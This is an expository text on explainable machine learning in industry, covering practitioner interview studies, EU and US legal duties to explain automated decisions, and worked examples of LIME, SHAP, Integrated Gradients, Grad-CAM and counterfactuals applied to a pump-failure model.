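The most detailed study of manufacturing was led from Siemens. Decker and colleagues conducted 36 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes. The interviewees included data scientists, managers, safety engineers, certification engineers and service technicians. The text gives the number of data scientists as 19, but the table of interviewees lists 11. The table's total for everyone in industrial automation is 19, which may explain the discrepancy. The researchers arranged the answers by the stages of CRISP-ML(Q).

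| Stage | What interviewees wanted from explanations | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Signs of wrong labels, bias or too little variety | Good industrial data are scarce, and access is often restricted |
| Building the model | Help in choosing the type of model and its settings, and a way to discuss it with domain experts | Existing methods mainly help with evaluation |
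| Evaluation | The causes of specific errors | Doubts about how methods cope with complex models, and about their strict assumptions |
| Deployment | Reasons in terms that the user knows, with more detail on request | Computing cost and a shortage of people who can interpret the results |
| Monitoring | The cause and urgency of an incident, and a recommended action | No agreement on who should monitor the model, or how |

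Interviewees agreed that industrial projects depend on domain experts. They help select data and features, define test cases and judge whether a model's decisions are correct. Without domain experts, a data scientist may need months to learn enough about the process. Explanations gave data scientists and domain experts something to discuss, and several interviewees preferred them to descriptive statistics for this purpose.

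This works only if the explanation uses the expert's own terms. Decker and colleagues give the example of a model that takes in raw sensor readings over time but is explained in terms of frequencies. At the pump plant, a score for reading number 4,812 would mean nothing to a maintenance engineer, who might well recognise a worn bearing from the frequency at which the pump vibrates. Somebody has to build that translation for each kind of machine and user, which adds to the cost of the explanation stage.

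However, the study interviewed only one domain expert, so the agreement about domain experts comes mostly from the people who need their help. The study also began with hypotheses about explainable AI (XAI), such as "XAI improves AI testing", which may have encouraged favourable answers.

The interviewees disagreed about using explanations to evaluate models. Some data scientists already used LIME and heatmaps extensively to trace errors. Others doubted the methods and relied on performance figures and tests of inputs against outputs. Even supporters found that explanations often failed to help with the critical decision of whether a model was ready for deployment. An explanation might show that the pump model uses vibration sensibly on past data, but plant staff also need to know what happens when a sensor fails or a new type of pump arrives.

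Interviewees repeatedly raised the problem of computing time. Methods that treat the model as a black box have to run it many times for each explanation, which may be acceptable for a monthly review but too slow for live alarms on two hundred pumps. Some interviewees also complained that the methods did not work well on data other than images. This is a serious limitation for factories, where, as Tan and Hoffmann point out, most data are tables or sensor readings over time.

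### Interviews about language models

Later interviews about models that process text found similar problems. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Their table lists ten people from industry and five from universities, although the text refers to only nine practitioners. Eight of the 15 had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

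Most interviewees wanted explanations so they could justify a model's output to users, clients or regulators, and fewer mentioned debugging. Explanation was a main requirement in the projects of seven interviewees, an additional feature for five, and not a consideration for three. In Bhatt and colleagues' study, five years earlier, debugging was the main use. Companies' priorities may have changed, but the two studies also recruited different kinds of people, so the comparison is weak evidence of a change.

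Interviewees complained about memory, computing time and the lack of an agreed way to judge explanations. Several of the projects sorted texts into categories, for example to detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs. Interviewees considered their usual methods infeasible for large language models such as ChatGPT. The interviews ended in September 2024, so they provide little evidence about the much larger models and AI agents that companies have adopted since.

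None of these studies can show what share of companies explain their models, because the researchers looked for people with relevant experience. Dhaini and colleagues, for example, contacted 94 experts in explainable language processing to get their 15 interviews. TRAIBER.NRW's description of explainable AI as practically indispensable for companies is advice about what firms should do. Finding out how many do it would take a representative survey.

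### Who answers for the decision

Stopping a pump costs money, so someone will have to justify it. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on models for oil pumps and power grids, described an engineer whose manager asks why the pump was stopped. An engineer who can name the factor behind the model's alarm has a better answer and may be able to prevent the failure from recurring.

The data scientists in the Siemens study also tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models, because they found the models hard to test and the risks hard to understand. Explanations helped them identify weak points and relieved part of the burden they felt. This could be good if they then correct the weak points. But a data scientist may also feel relieved because the explanation looks sensible, while the model's weaknesses remain.

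An explanation also does not determine who is responsible. Suppose the pump model misses a failure, and a feature attribution shows that a low temperature reading kept the risk score down. The sensor may have been faulty, in which case maintenance should perhaps have replaced it. The data scientist may have failed to test the model with faulty sensors, or a manager may have approved it for pumps it was never meant for. To determine who is responsible, the plant needs records of who approved what, based on which tests and with which known limits. The company remains liable in any case, and TRAIBER.NRW reminds firms that using AI does not reduce their liability.

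Safety engineers need more than this. According to the Siemens interviews, a safety argument typically relies on causes, whereas machine learning models rely on correlations. Interviewees thought that explanation methods could help find errors and support safety audits, but could not guarantee safety or establish a safety claim on their own. In future, they would probably be one part of a safety argument. A safety engineer cannot tell from a heatmap or a list of scores how often the model misses a dangerous fault, or whether a pressure valve will open if the model misses one.

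Interviewees also disagreed about what certifiers should ask for. Some favoured tests on datasets that only the certification authority could see, and thought the authority didn't need to understand the model. Others expected authorities to require developers to understand their models in depth. The data science director and the business team in the car-loan project had the same disagreement.

### When the law requires an explanation

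Whether a company has a legal duty to explain a model depends on what the model is for and whom its decisions affect. These are the main rules in the EU and the US as of December 2026:

| Rule | Who must explain to whom | Decisions or systems covered | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for the data, to the person concerned, on request | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | May 2018 |
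| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a system, to the organisation that uses it | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a system, to the affected person, on request | Significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III | Formally 2 August 2026, but disputable |
| US Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | Refusals of credit and other adverse credit decisions | Already in force |

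The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. If a computer makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide such information when they obtain the data. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a credit agency cannot then avoid the duty by leaving the formal decision to the lender.

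The Court explained what the information must contain in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then balances the company's interests against the customer's.

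A feature attribution may fall short of this. One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study hoped eventually to tell loan applicants, for example, that their age accounted for 55% of the decision. Applicants would not learn from this what could have changed the result. They could learn it from a counterfactual explanation, for example that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. The words "actually applied" also matter, because an explanation can satisfy a customer and still misdescribe the model.

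Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The providers' instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The article does not require feature attribution or any other specific method.

Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, this right also applies when a human made the decision based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

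An amendment to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply.

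The date for Article 86 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* places the postponed duties in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so read literally, Article 86 already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems as postponed. A company that received a request for an explanation now could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027.

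Much factory software falls outside all of these rules. The pump model processes no personal data and makes no decisions about people, so the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply. A camera that checks bottles for scratches is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. But if the company also used the camera's results to evaluate individual workers, the system could fall under the list's employment section.

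A system can also be high-risk because it performs a safety function, either in a regulated product that needs an outside conformity assessment or in critical infrastructure, for which the Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as a possible example. Article 13 would then apply, but Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure. For machinery, companies also have to consult the EU's Machinery Regulation. The full title of the 2026 amendment, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), indicates that it changed this regulation too.

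Loan models are subject to much stricter rules. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must generally state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The rule has no exception for complex models, and it covers business applicants as well as consumers, though some procedures differ.

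Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. A notice can therefore comply with the law and still be of little use to an applicant who wants to know what to change, or to a data scientist looking for faults. If the main reason is the applicant's age, an accurate notice would also reveal that the lender may have broken the Act's restrictions on using age.

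The commentary accepts several ways of selecting the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. These methods can produce different main reasons for the same model and application. Suppose a rejected applicant has 20 points for income and 12 for length of employment. People who only just qualified average 30 and 14, so the first method gives income as the main reason because it has the larger shortfall. All applicants average 24 and 20, so the second method gives length of employment.

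## How are explanations computed?

Feature attributions depend on what the input is compared with, even for a model as simple as the linear pump formula, 0.5 × vibration + 0.1 × (bearing temperature − 60). The pump at 6 mm/s and 75 °C scored 4.5, and vibration contributed 3 of those points compared with a pump that does not vibrate. If the average pump at the plant vibrates at 3 mm/s and runs at 65 °C, it scores 2. Compared with this average pump, vibration adds 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 1.5 points and temperature adds 0.1 × (75 − 65) = 1 point, which together account for the whole difference of 2.5.

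The reference input in such a comparison is the baseline. With a linear formula, each feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. This no longer works when the effect of one feature depends on another, as in this small model:

failure score = 0.1 + 0.3T + 0.2V + 0.2TV

T is 1 if the bearing is hot and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the vibration is strong and 0 if it is weak. The last term adds 0.2 only if T and V are both 1.

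| | Weak vibration (V = 0) | Strong vibration (V = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature (T = 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High temperature (T = 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A hot, strongly vibrating pump scores 0.8, which is 0.7 more than a cool pump with weak vibration. Most attribution methods divide this 0.7 between temperature and vibration, but not all in the same way.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature. It requires a trained model and a set of test cases with known outcomes. A program measures the model's error, shuffles the values of one feature among the cases, and measures the error again. After a shuffle of the temperatures, for example, pump 14 might have the temperature of pump 90 but keep its own vibration. The result is one number per feature:

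importance of feature j = error after shuffling j − error before shuffling

Suppose the four combinations of T and V are equally common in a large test set, and the model's scores are exactly right, so its error starts at zero. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) makes the same simplification to compare several measures of importance. Shuffling the temperatures gives half of the pumps the wrong value of T. This changes a pump's score by 0.3 if its vibration is weak and by 0.5 if its vibration is strong, so the average squared error rises to ½ × (0.3² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.085. Shuffling vibration raises it to ½ × (0.2² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.05, so temperature is the more important feature by this measure.

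Permutation importance depends on the test data as well as the model. For example, the model that raises an alarm whenever a pump has a second temperature probe uses only that feature. If the plant fits a second probe to every pump, all the values in that column are the same, so shuffling them changes nothing and the feature's permutation importance is zero. Shuffling can also produce combinations of readings that no real pump has, especially when features are correlated.

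### LIME: a simple formula for one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs similar to the one whose prediction is being explained. The formula's coefficients show which parts of that input raise or lower the prediction for it and similar inputs.

LIME first breaks the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then creates variants of the input by switching off random selections of components, for example by deleting words or greying out patches. It runs the black-box model on every variant and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. Finally, it looks for the formula g that minimises

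L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black-box model, z is a variant and z′ is the list of components that are on or off in it. L is therefore the weighted squared difference between the model and the simple formula. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues simply set a limit on the number of components, choose which ones to keep with a regression method called Lasso, and fit their coefficients by least squares. The weight of a variant falls with its distance D from the original input x:

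π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly it falls. For the hot, strongly vibrating pump, suppose LIME draws all four combinations of T and V equally often, and σ is such that the weight halves with each feature switched off. The best fit is then

g = 0.011 + 0.433T + 0.333V

This formula gives the pump a score of 0.778 instead of 0.8, and the two contributions add up to 0.767 instead of 0.7. If a smaller σ makes the weight fall to a tenth with each feature, the contributions become 0.482 and 0.382 for the same model and pump. A data scientist who reports only the coefficients therefore leaves out σ, which helped determine them.

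Results can also change from run to run because the variants are chosen at random. The components limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. No selection of patches can show that the colour of the whole image was decisive. A linear formula can also fit poorly if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. LIME can measure the fit on its own variants, so a team can at least detect a poor one.

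### Shapley values: averaging over the orders

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. For a model, the calculation divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction among the features.

For the pump, the computation starts from the baseline T = V = 0 and switches the two features to their actual values one after the other. The amount each feature adds depends on the order.

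| Order of entry | Added by T | Added by V |
|---|---|---|
| T, then V | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| V, then T | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 0.4 for temperature and 0.3 for vibration, and they add up to 0.7. The value for temperature is the 0.3 from its own term plus half of the 0.2 from the interaction, and the value for vibration is the 0.2 from its own term plus the other half.

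This equal division of the interaction is a convention, not a description of how heat and vibration damage a bearing. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to divide a similar interaction between fever and cough, an equal split was the most common answer. The convention therefore seems natural to people, but the resulting Shapley values don't show whether a model has an interaction. A different model, 0.1 + 0.4T + 0.3V, has none and yet gives this pump the same score and the same Shapley values. Cooling the bearing would lower the score by 0.5 in the first model and by 0.4 in the second, but an engineer who saw only the Shapley values could not tell this. To show the difference, Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values, which for the first model would be 0.3 for temperature alone, 0.2 for vibration alone and 0.2 for the pair.

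With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs through all sets of features that exclude i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and all others have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i switches from its baseline to its actual value after the features in S have done so. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all features.

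The formula is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies the four conditions listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The contributions add up to the total, interchangeable features receive equal amounts, a feature that never changes v receives nothing, and the contributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the contributions for each. However, the proof takes v as given, so it does not establish what the model's output should be when a feature is missing.

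*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values for models. It also showed that LIME and several older methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one contribution per feature. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) describes SHAP as an industry standard and suggests that data scientists often use it because they do not know the alternatives well.

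### What the baseline does to the scores

A temperature sensor always reports some value, so a program cannot simply take temperature out of a trained model. It has to replace the reading with another one, and its choice affects the result. These are the Shapley values for the same pump and model with different baselines:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | T | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
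| Cool, weak vibration | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hot, weak vibration | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cool, strong vibration | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over the first two | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In the second row, temperature contributes nothing because the pump is as hot as the one it is compared with. All four rows are correct, but they explain different comparisons. The first explains why the pump scores higher than a cool pump with weak vibration, and the second explains why it scores higher than another hot pump. In the last row, half of the reference pumps are hot, as they might be in summer, and vibration moves ahead of temperature in the ranking.

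Many programs use a baseline of zero for every feature by default. For the real pumps, this would mean a bearing at 0 °C, no vibration and no pressure, as in a pump switched off in winter. The meaning of zero can also be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a model whose output is 10 points lower for men. Compared with the zero baseline, a man's gender contributes nothing if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model makes the same predictions in both cases. Similarly, if an inspection system uses a black image as its baseline, the pixels of a black scratch match the baseline and receive no credit for the alarm.

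For reasons like these, Chen and colleagues prefer to average over a set of baselines, usually drawn from the training or test data. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that replacing features one by one can create unrealistic inputs, whether the replacements come from a single reference case or a distribution. Methods also differ in whether the replacement values must be consistent with the values left unchanged, which matters when features are correlated.

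Someone still has to decide which cases belong in a set of baselines. For a pump alarm, healthy pumps under the same load would be a sensible comparison, since the engineer presumably wants to know how this pump differs from them. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose that studies report the baseline and other settings along with the scores.

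### Estimating Shapley values

The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. It is 4 for the pump example, which has two features, about a million for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Programs therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the combinations.

The simplest way is to draw random orders of entry and average what each feature adds. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee proposed a more economical method, KernelSHAP, which fits a linear formula as LIME does but replaces LIME's weights. If k of the d features have their actual values in a combination, its weight is

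(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d. In practice this means that the formula must match the model exactly for the baseline and for the case in question. For the pump, it must give 0.1 and 0.8, so the two contributions have to add up to 0.7. The two remaining combinations have equal weight, and the best fit is 0.4 for temperature and 0.3 for vibration, the same as the Shapley values. With many features, KernelSHAP samples the combinations and the result is again an estimate.

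Chen and colleagues compared such estimators on boosted-tree models, for which they could also compute the exact values. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that samples each combination together with its opposite approached the exact values fastest. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most did better. FastSHAP instead trains a second model to predict the Shapley values. Each explanation is then fast to compute, but its accuracy depends on how well the second model has learned to predict those values.

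### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, a program can instead calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. This requires access to the inside of the model and shows only how a very small change to a feature would affect the output. Gradients are useless for explaining a decision tree, because its output stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them.

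Gradients can be applied to the small pump model if T and V can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient is then 0.3 + 0.2V for temperature and 0.2 + 0.2T for vibration. At T = V = 1, these are 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, more than the 0.7 to be divided between the two inputs.

Gradients can also miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a failure score stopped rising once vibration reached 10 mm/s, the gradient for a pump at 12 mm/s would be zero, even though vibration had raised its score.

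Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the pump, the line goes from T = V = 0 to T = V = 1, so both features equal α along it. Temperature's contribution is the average of 0.3 + 0.2α, which is 0.4, and vibration's is the average of 0.2 + 0.2α, which is 0.3. As with Shapley values, the contributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and the baseline.

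Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result for the pump, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values divide the credit equally because neither input can raise the output while the other is still at zero. The researchers consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

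In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the contributions for the pump come to 0.405 and 0.305, a total of 0.71. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%. They recommend comparing the total with the actual difference and adding points if they differ. This check can show that too few points were used, but not that the baseline is unsuitable.

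### Heatmaps for images

An image model can have 150,000 inputs, and a list of that many contributions would be unreadable, so programs display them as heatmaps. The heatmaps that revealed the copyright tags on the horse photographs came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they supplied:

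Rᵢ = Σ over j of [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ over i′ of xᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the amount that unit j in the later layer divides among its inputs, xᵢ is the output of unit i in the earlier layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. If a unit has 0.8 to pass back and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total is the same in every layer. Some variants of the rule keep the result stable when the denominator is close to zero.

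Grad-CAM produces a coarser map with less work. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record the response of each filter in a grid called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, where the maps respond to parts of objects but still preserve their position. The method first calculates how strongly each feature map A affects the score y for a class such as "defect". It does so by averaging the gradients over the Z positions in the map:

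aₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over positions of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ over k of aₖAₖ)

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their responses are 2 and 3, the heatmap value is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Where the responses are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, so the heatmap value is set to zero.

The heatmap indicates which parts of the image the network used as evidence for the class, but not which parts it used as evidence against it. Its values do not add up to the score. The heatmap is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, it had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If a hairline scratch and a spot of glare fall within the same cell, the heatmap cannot show which of them triggered the alarm.

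### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A program needs the model, the case, the desired decision and a measure of distance between inputs. It then looks for the closest input that produces that decision:

find the x* that minimises distance(x, x*), subject to f(x*) ≤ threshold

If the plant raises an alarm at any score above 0.5, either of two single changes would have prevented the alarm for the hot, strongly vibrating pump. It would have scored 0.3 at normal temperature and 0.4 with weak vibration. If the threshold is 0.35, only the change in temperature is enough. The Shapley values are 0.4 for temperature and 0.3 for vibration in both cases, because they divide the score between the two features without using the threshold.

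Someone has to decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as one millimetre per second of vibration, and this choice can change the counterfactual. They also have to exclude changes that make no sense, such as making a loan applicant younger or giving a pump negative pressure. Even a sensible counterfactual describes the model rather than the machine. For example, cooling the bearing with a fan might bring the score below the threshold without repairing anything.

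### One prediction or the whole model

LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and counterfactuals explain one prediction at a time. Permutation importance summarises the model's performance on a whole set of cases. A common way to get a summary from SHAP is to average the absolute values of the contributions over many cases.

Such an average can hide a feature that is decisive in only a few cases. Suppose a leak sensor adds 0.6 to the failure score in 5 cases out of 1,000 and nothing in the others, while vibration shifts every score by 0.05. The leak sensor's average is 0.003, far below vibration's, although it may be the only reason for those five alarms. Instead of averaging, Ribeiro and colleagues propose a procedure that picks a few varied cases, which together cover the important features, and shows the explanation for each.

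Summaries of a model's output also differ from summaries of its accuracy. If a model has partly memorised the pumps' serial numbers, the serial number's average SHAP contribution may be large. But shuffling the serial numbers of new pumps may barely raise the error, since the memorised numbers don't help the model predict for those pumps. A team should therefore look at the output to learn what the model uses, and at the error to decide which sensors are worth paying for. Shapley values can also be used to study accuracy. *qshap* (2026) applies them to boosted trees to divide up R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for.

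Some older summaries of tree models are unreliable even as measures of how much the model relies on each feature. Gain, a popular one, adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the squared error during training. Lundberg and colleagues compare two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. In the first, the risk is 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. In the second, cough adds another 10, so it matters more than in the first. Yet with one person for each of the four combinations of symptoms, the gain for cough falls from 3,200 to 2,500. This happens because the second tree tests for cough first, and in these trees the later split gets more of the credit for the interaction. Permutation importance and average SHAP contributions both rank cough above fever in the second tree.

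### Computing costs and tree models

An average over thousands of explanations is practical only if each one is fast. The main costs are as follows:

| Method | Access required | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Inputs, outputs and known outcomes | One run through the test set per feature and shuffle |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | One model run per variant, often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | Inputs and outputs | 2ᵈ combinations for each baseline |
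| KernelSHAP | Inputs and outputs | One model run per sampled combination and baseline |
| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | Proportional to trees × end points × depth² |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations per baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Inner layers of a convolutional network | One forward and part of one backward pass |
| Counterfactuals | Inputs and outputs, sometimes gradients | Depends on the search |

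In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a 1,000-tree model using 5,000 variants of the input, but about ten minutes for a large image network. Today's hardware is faster, but computing time still depends mainly on the number of model runs. If KernelSHAP uses 2,000 combinations and 100 baselines for a pump model that processes 100,000 inputs per second, one explanation needs 200,000 model runs and takes two seconds. That is fine for an occasional alarm, but explaining the current scores of all two hundred pumps takes almost seven minutes.

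*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact calculation is generally feasible only if the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit. Tree models have such a structure. In an ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, every end point depends on at most six features, even if the plant has a hundred sensors. The other features have a Shapley value of zero for that end point. Because the ensemble's prediction is the sum of its trees' predictions, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. An algorithm can therefore solve many small problems instead of one enormous one.

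Lundberg and colleagues introduced Tree SHAP, which moves down each tree and tracks the proportion of combinations of each size that would reach each end point, so it doesn't have to go through even the combinations of those six features one by one. It separates the combinations by size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. This reduces the work from trees × end points × 2ᵈ to trees × end points × depth². For the 500 trees, with 64 end points each, the first product has more than 30 digits, while the second is about 1.2 million. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Neural networks have no comparable shortcut, since each unit typically combines many inputs, and Deep SHAP, the fast SHAP method for them, is generally an approximation.

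The two versions of Tree SHAP handle missing features differently. The interventional version uses a set of baseline cases, and its running time grows with the size of the set. The path-dependent version needs no such set. When it reaches a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way, so the training data serve as the baseline. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice, although it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

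Recent work has made both versions faster. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes SHAP values with a baseline dataset in linear time. For the path-dependent version, Wettenstein and colleagues use an equivalent formula for the Shapley value. They treat every other feature as present with probability p, compute what the feature in question adds on average, and then average that result over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the small pump model, temperature adds 0.3 + 0.2p, which again averages to 0.4. For large trees, their program needs only eight values of p to reach the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

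On an ordinary processor, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as the previous one across 12 test models. For the slowest model with a thousand trees, the time to explain 1,000 cases fell from 29 seconds to 7.7. The new method also avoids rounding errors that made the old one unstable for trees more than 32 levels deep. Explaining such deep trees can also be slow. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that the established Tree SHAP method took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per case on text-classification ensembles up to 100 levels deep.

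Wettenstein and colleagues' CPU code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. In May 2026 they expected it to appear in the first release after version 3.2.0, while the GPU version was still in progress. The shap package passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost, so its users get the faster method without changing their code. The baseline stays the same, so a data scientist who wants to compare an alarm with healthy pumps under the same load still has to select those pumps and use the interventional calculation.

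## What would it mean for a model to use the right features?

When a feature attribution ranks bearing temperature first for pump 14, an engineer may conclude that the model uses the right features. This could mean that the model's output depends on the temperature reading. It could also mean that temperature is associated with failure, so it helps predict which pumps will break down. Or it could mean that this association will still hold when the plant uses the model.

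Dependence is a property of the model, and a data scientist can establish it by changing the reading and running the model again. Association is a property of the data and exists whether or not anyone trains a model. Stability depends on how the pumps, the sensors and the people around them produce the data, including data that do not exist yet. A feature can have some of these properties and lack others:

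| Feature at the pump plant | Does the output depend on it? | Is it associated with failure? | Is the association stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, in a sound model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as long as worn bearings vibrate |
| Presence of a second probe, in a model that raises alarms from it | Yes | Yes | No, it reflects the technicians' habit |
| A duplicate temperature sensor that the model does not read | No | Yes | Yes |
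| Temperature of the pump hall, in a model that uses it to correct another reading | Yes | Not on its own | The correction is stable |

A score computed from the model can, at most, directly measure how much the model depends on a feature. Vibration may score as high as the second probe, even though the second probe is spurious, because nothing in the model distinguishes a signal caused by a worn bearing from one caused by a technician's habit.

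A feature can be stable without being a cause. Wear makes a bearing vibrate, so vibration is a good warning of failure, but damping the vibration would not repair the bearing. A plant can predict failures from reliable signs, but it needs to know the causes to prevent them.

### Alone or in combination

Association can also mean either that a feature predicts the outcome on its own or that it improves prediction when added to other features. Suppose a pump should run exactly when its valve is open, and any mismatch is a fault. If the valve is open half the time and the pump runs half the time, independently of each other, half of all cases are faults whether the valve is open or closed. Knowing only the valve's position therefore doesn't help predict faults, and neither does knowing only whether the pump is running, but the two together identify every fault. In contrast, if a sensor predicts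 failure, a second copy of it also predicts failure on its own but adds nothing to the first. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) points out that neither kind of association implies the other, and that no single score can measure both.

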